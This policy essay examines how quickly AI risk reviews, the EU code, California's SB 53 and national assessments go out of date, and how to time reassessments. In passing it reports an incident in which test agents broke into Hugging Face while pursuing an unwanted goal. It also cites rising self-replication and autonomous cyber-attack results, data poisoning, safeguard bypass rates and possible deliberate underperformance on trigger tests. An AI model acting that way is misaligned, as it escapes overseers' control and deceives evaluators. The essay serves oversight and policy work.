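Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started publishing shorter "Key Updates" because a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. In the foreword to the first update, Bengio wrote that significant changes could happen on "a timescale of months, sometimes weeks".

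That update came out on 15 October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The original report's content dated from late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were still new. By the time of the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), these models were in everyday use and had changed several of the main results:

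- The best models solved over 60% of a standard set of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024.
- They answered about 26% of the questions in a very difficult expert exam, while models from early 2024 had answered less than 5%.
- The task time horizon of the leading model had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year.

The update also changed the discussion of biological risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. Other conclusions hardly changed. AI had little measurable effect on total employment, and the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service.

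The second update, on 25 November 2025, covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI, more than double the number a year earlier. But attackers given ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

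The updates covered different subjects, so each subject was revised less often than the publication dates suggest. Readers following cyber risk got new evidence in January 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, but those following safeguards waited until November 2025 for the first revision. The updates also came late in the year between editions. Readers waited more than eight months for the first update, then received both updates and a new edition within 16 weeks. Spacing the updates evenly would have cut the longest wait to about four months without extra work.

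The writers don't seem to have kept up that pace in 2026. *Second key update* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources last revised on 1 June 2026, still mentioned only two Key Updates since January 2025. If none has appeared since, readers in December 2026 are using a report whose newest evidence is at least a year old. Task time horizons would have grown about tenfold in that year.

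### How quickly its conclusions aged

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks but were improving in relevant areas.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was strong evidence that a model could enter another company's systems while pursuing an unwanted goal, although it was a single case and basic security mistakes contributed to it. It did not meet the report's definition because people stopped the agents. Still, a reader who relied on the February summary would not have expected such an incident by the summer.

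The first Key Update's account of cyber attacks had a similar problem. In October 2025, it described significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out a full attack without human guidance. Six months later, a model broke into the AI Security Institute's small test network on its own. The description may well have been correct when it was written, but a reader in April 2026 could not tell from the text that it was out of date.

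### The AI Security Institute's trends report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from two years of the institute's own tests on more than 30 advanced systems. Running the tests itself means the institute doesn't have to wait for other researchers to publish. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its lag was also about two months.

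Staff used several methods. They gave models sets of questions with known answers, asked them to write laboratory instructions, placed them in simulated computer networks and had experts try to defeat their safeguards. They also compared what people could do with and without AI. The main results were:

| Subject | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% completed in early 2024 | 50% completed in 2025 |
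| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | 5% success in 2023 | 60% success in 2025 |

The last row is the closest to regular official data on loss of control. The rise from 5% to 60% in two years is a good reason to reconsider any assessment that assumes models cannot copy themselves, even though the tests are simplified and the institute had found no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

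The institute put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks at no more than roughly eight months, so the true pace could have been faster. At eight months, task length would grow a little under threefold in a year. An official who treated the upper limit as a central estimate would have expected too little change by the end of 2026.

The institute also states that the report is not a forecast, and it gives no probability that any of the harms will occur. No one outside the institute has to respond to the report. Between overviews, the institute publishes individual results, such as its network tests of April and December 2026. This gets urgent findings out quickly, but readers have to work out for themselves how far each trend has moved.

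### The United Nations panel

The United Nations' newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They must summarise existing research in one report a year and can publish shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel can't cover military AI or tell governments what to do.

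The UN General Assembly approved the members of its global AI safety panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). American opposition could limit the panel's influence in a country where several leading AI developers are based.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, less than five months after the vote and five days before the intergovernmental meeting it was meant to inform. It concluded that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel planned its next annual report, which a United Nations (2026) press release called the first comprehensive one, for the second such meeting, in May 2027. The panel has kept to its timetable so far, but that report will better test whether it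 can continue to do so.

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September, 82 days after the preliminary report. It covered the Hugging Face break-in, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates to between May and July, so the brief came out about two months after the incident ended. By comparison, the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 did not appear in the British public register for two years.

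According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers had long warned about the combination of a model with an unwanted goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it to. The panel found all three conditions in this incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. It released an "advance unedited version" to publish in time for a meeting of world leaders.

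In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned why the panel had picked this incident over others and criticised how little outsiders can see of its workings. They also argued that the panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about AI models. The criticism of the choice is fair, because the panel has published no criteria for what deserves a brief. The argument about oversight is less convincing, because the United Nations' own summary gives overlooked security practices as the immediate lesson. The distinction still matters to a risk assessor, because a problem with one company's security calls for different precautions from a problem with how all companies train their models.

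Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so if the panel's conclusions match those of the International AI Safety Report, officials should not count them as two fully independent opinions.

### The European six-month rule

The reviews above depend on what researchers can publish or test. Developers know more about their own models, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks them to share some of what they know. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

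The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. A company that has signed the code writes a "model report" for the European Commission's AI Office before selling such a model in the EU. The company has to explain how it assessed the risks, including cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. It must also say why it considers those risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

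The company has to send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The code lets the company skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

Some events require an earlier update, whenever the company has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. The examples in the code include:

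- further training, new tools or more computing power that materially changes what the model can do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were misleading, or much better ways of testing

If the company itself plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The Hugging Face break-in could also have obliged other companies to update their reports, if their models were similar to OpenAI's and the incident undermined their case for accepting the risks.

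The six-month limit may rarely matter for a company that releases models quickly. Each new model needs its own report, so a developer that releases a better model every three months already gives the AI Office new information about its best system that often. The limit is more useful when a company keeps one model on sale for a long time while gradually improving it. Six months, the longest permitted wait, is short compared with the revision cycle of a national register. At the late-2026 pace, task time horizons would grow about threefold in that time.

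### California's reports on internal use

The European model reports mostly cover models that companies sell. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write software or do AI research. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026, directly addresses this internal use.

The law places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing.

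California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes some disasters that would get only a middling impact score on the British scale, such as an incident with 51 deaths.

Three months is the shortest regular cycle of any review described here, but the law sets no specific limit on how long a "reasonable" schedule can be. A company that chose to report once a year could argue that its assessments take that long.

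Frontier developers must file an extra report with the office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year and explain any major change within 30 days.

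The 10²⁶ threshold for computing power is a weakness because a company that found a much more efficient training method could build a very capable model and stay below it. The threshold counts later training as well as the first run, but not the computing power a model uses when answering questions. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that recent improvements had come largely without bigger training runs, and thought this had important implications for governance.

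### Compliance in 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have met either set of deadlines. Under the European code, companies send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. SB 53 exempts the Californian summaries from the state's public records law. A researcher therefore can't find out how many reports arrived, how late they were or how much they changed from one to the next.

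Enforcement is also recent. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but under its original timetable the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The lawsuit is evidence that a state government will act on such incidents, but neither it nor a ruling on them would show whether OpenAI sent its summaries of internal risk on time.

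Both governments could report on compliance without revealing trade secrets. An annual count of the reports due, received and late would show whether the short cycles are being followed.

### The reviews compared

| Review | Evidence | Revision cycle | What leads to an extra update | Who must act on it | Schedule so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | 1 year | Developments the writers think important | Nobody | Two editions a year apart; two Key Updates in 2025, none listed by June 2026 |
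| Frontier AI Trends Report | The AI Security Institute's tests | No fixed cycle known | New test results, published separately | Nobody | First edition in December 2025 |
| UN panel's reports | Published research | 1 year | Any subject the panel thinks necessary | Nobody | Preliminary report in July 2026 and first brief in September; full report due in 2027 |
| Model reports under the EU code | The developer's tests and monitoring | Up to 6 months for its most capable models | Material changes to the model, its use or the evidence; serious incidents | The developer; the AI Office can enforce the AI Act | Not public |
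| Summaries under SB 53 | The developer's assessments of internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Changes to the schedule or assessment; incidents have separate deadlines | The developer; the attorney general can sue | Not public |

No one has to respond to the three public reviews, and the two with legal force are mostly secret. An official in a national government may therefore have no access to those two, even though developers' own evidence is likely to be the most recent.

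### From AI capabilities to national scores

None of these reviews can replace a national risk assessment. The public ones mainly track what AI can do, and the developers' reports each cover a single company. A national assessment has to compare AI with floods, pandemics and war, which requires estimating the likelihood and impact of specific events.

The AI Security Institute's trends report describes one of the institute's studies, in which people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet.

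Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the probability of success by less than 4.7. If 10% of people succeed without AI, the figure rises to about 34%, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeed without it, the figure rises to 82%, or 1.6 times as many. If the owner of a biological risk accepts the first estimate and assumes that everything else about an attack stays the same, the likelihood of the attack also rises 3.4-fold. That is less than one fivefold step on the British scale, so the score might not change.

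Other factors may change, however. More people might attempt an attack if the instructions were easier to get. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, where the 2026 trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI. The institute's result is useful evidence about one step, but someone who understands the whole attack has to combine it with evidence about the other steps.

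Officials also have to combine the reports on individual companies. If 12 developers each correctly estimated a 0.5% chance that their models would cause a certain kind of disaster within five years, each company's risk would score 2 for likelihood on the British scale. If the risks were independent, the country would face about a 5.8% chance of at least one such disaster, which scores 4. An official would need all 12 estimates to calculate this, but the European code and SB 53 don't require companies to express risk in a form that would allow it.

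### How findings reach national assessors

In Britain, risk owners already have to consider how AI affects each acute risk, and the AI Security Institute's test results are an obvious source of evidence. The institute is part of the science department, which keeps the AI risk register. But no published rule requires risk owners to use new test results.

The best-documented transfer of evidence is from the National Cyber Security Centre to the first Key Update, which cites the centre's forecast that AI will almost certainly make cyber attacks more effective by 2027. Citing the forecast is reasonable, but a British official who took the update as independent support for it would partly be counting the same forecast twice.

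The UN panel's work excludes military AI, so a national assessor who wants to know how AI affects the likelihood of war will have to look elsewhere. The Australian government helps to publicise the International AI Safety Report but has no national risk assessment in which to use its findings.

California may have the shortest route from AI developers' risk summaries to wider disaster planning. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and also prepares the state for earthquakes, floods and wildfires. It therefore holds confidential evidence about AI and has experience of comparing it with other dangers. SB 53 allows the office to pass incident reports to the federal government and requires it to publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027. The law doesn't require the office to include the risk summaries in its wider disaster planning.

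## Deciding when to reassess

Officials in California and Brussels now receive new evidence about AI every few months. A national government still has to decide when such evidence justifies changing its own assessment, using one of three rules. Under a fixed-date rule, officials reassess a risk at set intervals, such as every two years. Under a trigger rule, they reassess it when an event named in advance occurs, such as a model breaking into a test network. Under continuous monitoring, a team follows the evidence all year and decides case by case whether to change a score.

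Officials on a fixed schedule may wait months before they act on an urgent result. A trigger works only for changes that somebody anticipated. A monitoring team can respond to any change, but it can also put off decisions indefinitely because it has no deadlines. The UK's dynamic process is closest to continuous monitoring and has the same weakness, since no published rule requires a department to rescore a risk.

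### Who would review AI, and with what power

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers), a plan for the United States that combines scheduled reports with triggers for more detailed ones. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* proposes a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, that would report to Congress every quarter, or more often if the risks grew. Each report would cover the state of AI, what agencies were doing about the risks, how much risk remained and what new powers the agencies needed. Congress could also name triggers that would require a more detailed report.

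The group's power would come mainly from its access to Congress. It could ask for a new law but not make one, and AI companies would at first share information voluntarily. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and reporting in case the voluntary system fails, but they leave Congress to choose the triggers. This is a significant gap, because a trigger's value depends on its exact wording.

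Two proposals from 2026 focus on the flow of evidence. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes making the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies the central point for information on AI risk. The office would combine classified intelligence with what the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, learns from companies and outside testers, then pass warnings to agencies and industry. It would have to do this continuously, though it announced deep staff cuts in 2025.

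The other proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, responds to Executive Order 14409, which has a small group of national security officials develop a classified way to measure AI models' cyber abilities. The proposal calls for outside assessment and for published criteria for choosing which "trusted partners" get early access to frontier models. An independent assessor would make it harder for officials to overlook an unwelcome result.

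A British version of the quarterly plan could use existing bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) would supply test results, the Cabinet Office would ask the department responsible for each affected risk to respond, and a parliamentary committee would receive regular reports. The committee could question ministers but couldn't change a risk score. It would have more influence if departments had to reply within, say, 30 days, with either a new score or a reason for keeping the old one.

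### How often a review is worth its cost

A simple model shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose each review costs *c*, and the yearly cost of relying on its findings grows by *k* for each year of their age. If officials repeat the review every *T* years, the findings are *T*/2 years old on average, so

average yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *kT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

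*T* = √(2*c*/*k*)

If *c* and *k* are both 2 (in millions of pounds, for example), the best interval is 1.41 years, or about 17 months. If *k* quadruples to 8, it halves to about 8.5 months.

| Interval between reviews | Yearly cost if *k* = 2 | Yearly cost if *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 8.5 months | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 17 months | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 9.0 |

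Nobody has published values of *c* or *k* for a national risk assessment, but the table suggests that officials don't need precise ones. If an office didn't know whether *k* was 2 or 8, it could review the risk every year, and the cost would be only 6% above the minimum in either case. Reviewing it every two years would cost 59% more than the minimum if *k* were 8.

The production lag adds an annual cost of *k* times the lag in years, whatever the interval between reviews. With a ten-month lag and *k* at 8, this is 6.7 a year, more than the total cost of the best schedule. An office with such a lag should shorten it before adding more reviews.

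Under the model, the quarterly reports that Egan and colleagues propose are reasonable if they are brief. Three months is the best interval only if *k* is 32 times *c*, which is hard to believe for a full reassessment with new scenarios and expert panels. But if *c* were 0.1 for a short update and *k* were 2, the best interval would be just under four months.

### Sudden jumps

The model assumes that findings lose value steadily. But AI test results can stay flat for months and then change abruptly, which is a reason to reassess when a trigger occurs rather than on fixed dates.

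Suppose old findings do no harm until a jump occurs, and each jump then adds a cost of 2 a year until a review takes it into account. Jumps come once a year on average, a review costs 2, and its results take two months to arrive. The best fixed schedule costs about 3.2 a year, including the effect of that delay. A perfect trigger, which starts a review as soon as a jump occurs, costs about 2.3 a year, because officials carry out one review per jump and rely on outdated findings for only two months each time.

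But each false alarm would cost another 2, so the trigger loses its advantage at about two false alarms every five years. Triggers do better when jumps are rarer and larger. If a jump came every four years and cost 8 a year until a review caught it, the fixed schedule would still cost 3.2 a year, but the trigger would cost only 0.8. The trigger would then lose its advantage at slightly more than one false alarm a year.

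They could also check each alarm before ordering a full review. If the check cost 0.1 and reliably identified false alarms, even the office facing yearly jumps could tolerate about seven false alarms a year.

### Replaying 2026

The two main cyber results of 2026 show how much the choice of rule affects timing. In April, a model completed AISI's small test network for the first time, and in December AISI reported that two models had beaten its hardest one. The next table assumes that every review takes two months, about as long as the fastest existing public review. The trigger is the first time a model completes, unaided, the hardest network AISI has tested so far.

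| Rule | April result enters the assessment | December result enters the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years, evidence closing in January 2026 and 2028 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Every two years, evidence closing in January 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Every six months, evidence closing on 1 January and 1 July | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| Trigger | June 2026 | February 2027 |
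| Continuous monitoring | Within days, if someone acts | Within days, if someone acts |

The trigger would have brought the April result into the assessment 9 to 21 months sooner than a two-yearly review. The gain over a six-monthly review is much smaller, about three months for the April result and one month for the December result. A government could therefore get most of the benefit from a six-monthly schedule without defining a trigger.

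Three months could still matter if an open-weight model, which attackers can run without safeguards, soon catches up with the leading closed ones. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months, and the gap was narrower in later tests. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the most recent jumps. But if one had matched the April result six months later, in October, the triggered review would have given officials four months' notice, compared with one month from the six-monthly review.

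Continuous monitoring is in theory the fastest rule for deciding when to reassess, but a quick public warning, like the one described in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), doesn't by itself change a score in the national assessment.

### How the wording of a trigger changes the date

The trigger in the table fits the April result because its wording is based on that result. Officials writing a trigger in 2025 could easily have chosen a different one.

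AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten in May. If the trigger for reassessment had required success in at least half the attempts, it would have fired in May rather than April.

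Ten attempts are also too few for a precise threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed fewer than five times in ten, and so fail to trigger the alarm, about 38% of the time.

Tracking partial progress would have given an earlier warning. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A trigger set at half the steps would have fired for Opus 4.6, before any model had finished the attack. Such a trigger would probably produce more false alarms, but it would give officials more time to prepare.

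A trigger can also become useless once models pass it. A trigger based only on the first network would have had nothing left to detect by December, when GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest network in all 12 runs. AISI had already warned in April that tests without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Officials therefore need to review the triggers whenever the testers replace a test.

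Even a well-chosen trigger only determines when officials should reassess. For December, they would also have to consider safeguards, which the testers had disabled. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of disguised requests for disallowed cyber help in the company's own tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

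### How quickly medical reviews go out of date

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A systematic review collects all the research on a question, such as whether a drug works, and new trials can overturn its conclusions. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews until new evidence gave a strong reason to update them, such as new information about harm or a change of at least half in the size of a treatment's main effect.

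The median review went five and a half years before needing an update, but 23% needed one within two years of publication, and 7% were already out of date when they appeared. If every review had the same constant chance of going out of date each year, about 22% would do so within two years, which is very close to the observed 23%. On those figures, reviews need checking from the time they are published.

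Much of the reviews' early ageing happened before publication. Only 11% of reviews needed an update within two years of the end of their search for studies. This supports the model's result that a long production lag can do more harm than a long interval between assessments.

Updating every review on a schedule can waste skilled work. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined 204 updated reviews that combined trial results on their main question. In 111 of them, the update added no new trials to that analysis, and only eight of the 204 updates (4%) changed the conclusion. Confirming an old answer has some value, but that is a low rate of change for so much work.

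One response is to do a quick check before a full reassessment. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that searched for new evidence on 24 reviews and rated how urgently each needed an update. This is a working example of the quick check in the model above, and a risk department could do much the same with new AI test results.

Officials should probably reassess AI more often than the medical figures imply. Reviews in research fields with many new publications stay current for a median of just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. Leading AI models change much more in that time than most treatments do.

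### Living reviews that stopped living

Researchers promise to keep updating a living systematic review as evidence arrives, so it is the nearest medical equivalent to a rolling risk assessment. Covid-19 was a demanding test of that promise. In *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) examined 25 such reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces medical evidence. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated. Six had updates planned every four to six months, and only one kept to its schedule.

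The reviews of treatments and prevention that were still officially living included 118 trials and, by the researchers' estimate, omitted another 119 that were available. Authors blamed lost funding, editorial delays and the work of sifting through search results. Their commitment also faded as normal work resumed after the emergency. Some thought their conclusions were still sound but had no way to tell readers so.

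Cochrane was not unusual. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of living reviews with a set schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. It also describes how the Pan American Health Organization updated its review of Covid-19 treatments 48 times, expanding it from 44 studies to 924 trials. Frequent updating is possible, but an institution has to keep paying for it.

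These results are a warning for the UK's dynamic process, because officials can call an assessment "dynamic" without keeping it up to date. If they printed a date beside each score, they should also update that date when a check leaves the score unchanged, which would solve the problem that frustrated the Cochrane authors.

### Terror alerts with and without end dates

In March 2002, the American government introduced a trigger-based system for terrorism. Officials raised or lowered the threat level on a five-colour scale as intelligence changed, but it never fell below yellow, the middle colour. They raised the airline sector's level in August 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed it as orange in November 2010, by which time the alert gave travellers no new information.

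Raising the level was also expensive. Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level* quotes estimates that an orange alert cost the federal government $1 billion a week, so the 19-day alert over Christmas 2003 would have cost about $2.7 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists among the system's problems that warnings were often vague and did not specify what local governments should do. A task force concluded in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the colours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*.

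In April 2011, the department replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and carry an end date, as DHS's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) explains. An alert expires unless officials decide to extend it.

The new system had the opposite problem, because officials had set the threshold for an alert too high. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* reports that the department had never issued an alert, since no threat had reached the required level. The department therefore added a lower tier, the bulletin, for general trends.

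An AI review could copy both changes. If a test result fell short of the trigger, officials could send risk owners a short notice. If officials raised a score in response to a trigger, they could set a date by which they must confirm or lower it. Unlike a terrorist plot, which usually ends, an AI ability does not go away, so the end date should apply to the score and not to the evidence behind it.

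### False alarms and scarce experts

Alarm fatigue is a serious danger for any system with many indicators. If a team checked 20 measures every month and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get an average of 2.4 false alarms a year. That is six times as many as would be tolerable for the trigger in the example with yearly jumps, unless officials could screen alarms with little effort before starting a full review.

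People may also disagree about whether an alarm was false. Two months after the April result, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) was still weighing the evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's abilities. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. If a second company's model could do the same things, that was also a reason to reassess, because the ability was spreading. A review would have been worthwhile even if it left the score unchanged.

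The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million for CAISI, which they say received only $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 financial year. The top salary in the relevant government budget was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. If the same few people run the tests and write the reviews, more reviews could mean fewer tests.

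Software can take over some of the routine work. Natarajan and colleagues describe a screening tool that saves an estimated seven weeks on a medical review of 10,000 records, though people still have to check the output of such tools. For a national assessment, reserving full reviews for alarms that hold up after a first check would help more.

### Gamed triggers and political pressure

Once a company knows which result will start an official review, it has a reason to avoid that result. It could delay giving testers a new model or train the model to do badly on the test. Officials can make this harder by keeping the test's details secret and using several triggers, including incidents that the company does not control.

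Testers can also miss a jump in AI capabilities because they have not tested the right model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later. A trigger therefore needs to be combined with a fixed deadline, so that officials reassess the risk at least once a year even if the trigger is never met.

Political pressure can push for a reassessment or against one. Critics accused the Bush administration of using its colour-coded terrorism alerts for political purposes, and a minister who wants to attract AI companies might prefer to avoid a reassessment. Officials can reduce the pressure by publishing the trigger for reassessment in advance and having a technical body declare when a model has met it. A fixed date also offers some protection, because a missed deadline is visible, but a government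 can still abolish the office that writes the assessment, as happened with the American *Global Trends* series.

### When the response is slower than the review

Critics of faster reviews can reasonably argue that governments lose far more time responding to a risk than assessing it. Egan and colleagues estimate that a typical American regulation takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. The length of software task that AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days the US government took to produce its AI Action Plan in 2025.

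Suppose a response takes 30 months. With a two-year cycle and a two-month production lag, a new result waits 14 months on average before it enters the assessment, so the whole process takes 44 months. A triggered review would cut this to 32 months. Preparing the response in advance so that it takes six months would instead cut the total to 20 months, saving twice as much time as the triggered review. With both changes, the process would take eight months.

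The argument is much weaker for measures governments can take quickly. In 2024, the American cyber security agency ordered civilian departments to disconnect a vulnerable networking product within two days. When the response takes two days, almost all the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding that it matters.

Egan and colleagues propose speeding up the slower responses with "policy playbooks", which set out in advance the legal powers available for each kind of AI risk and the decision-makers whom officials must inform. Such plans also go out of date. The American government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and made no substantive revision until it released a draft update in late 2024, which it had not finalised by November 2025. Any trigger for reassessing a risk score should therefore also prompt a review of the response plan.
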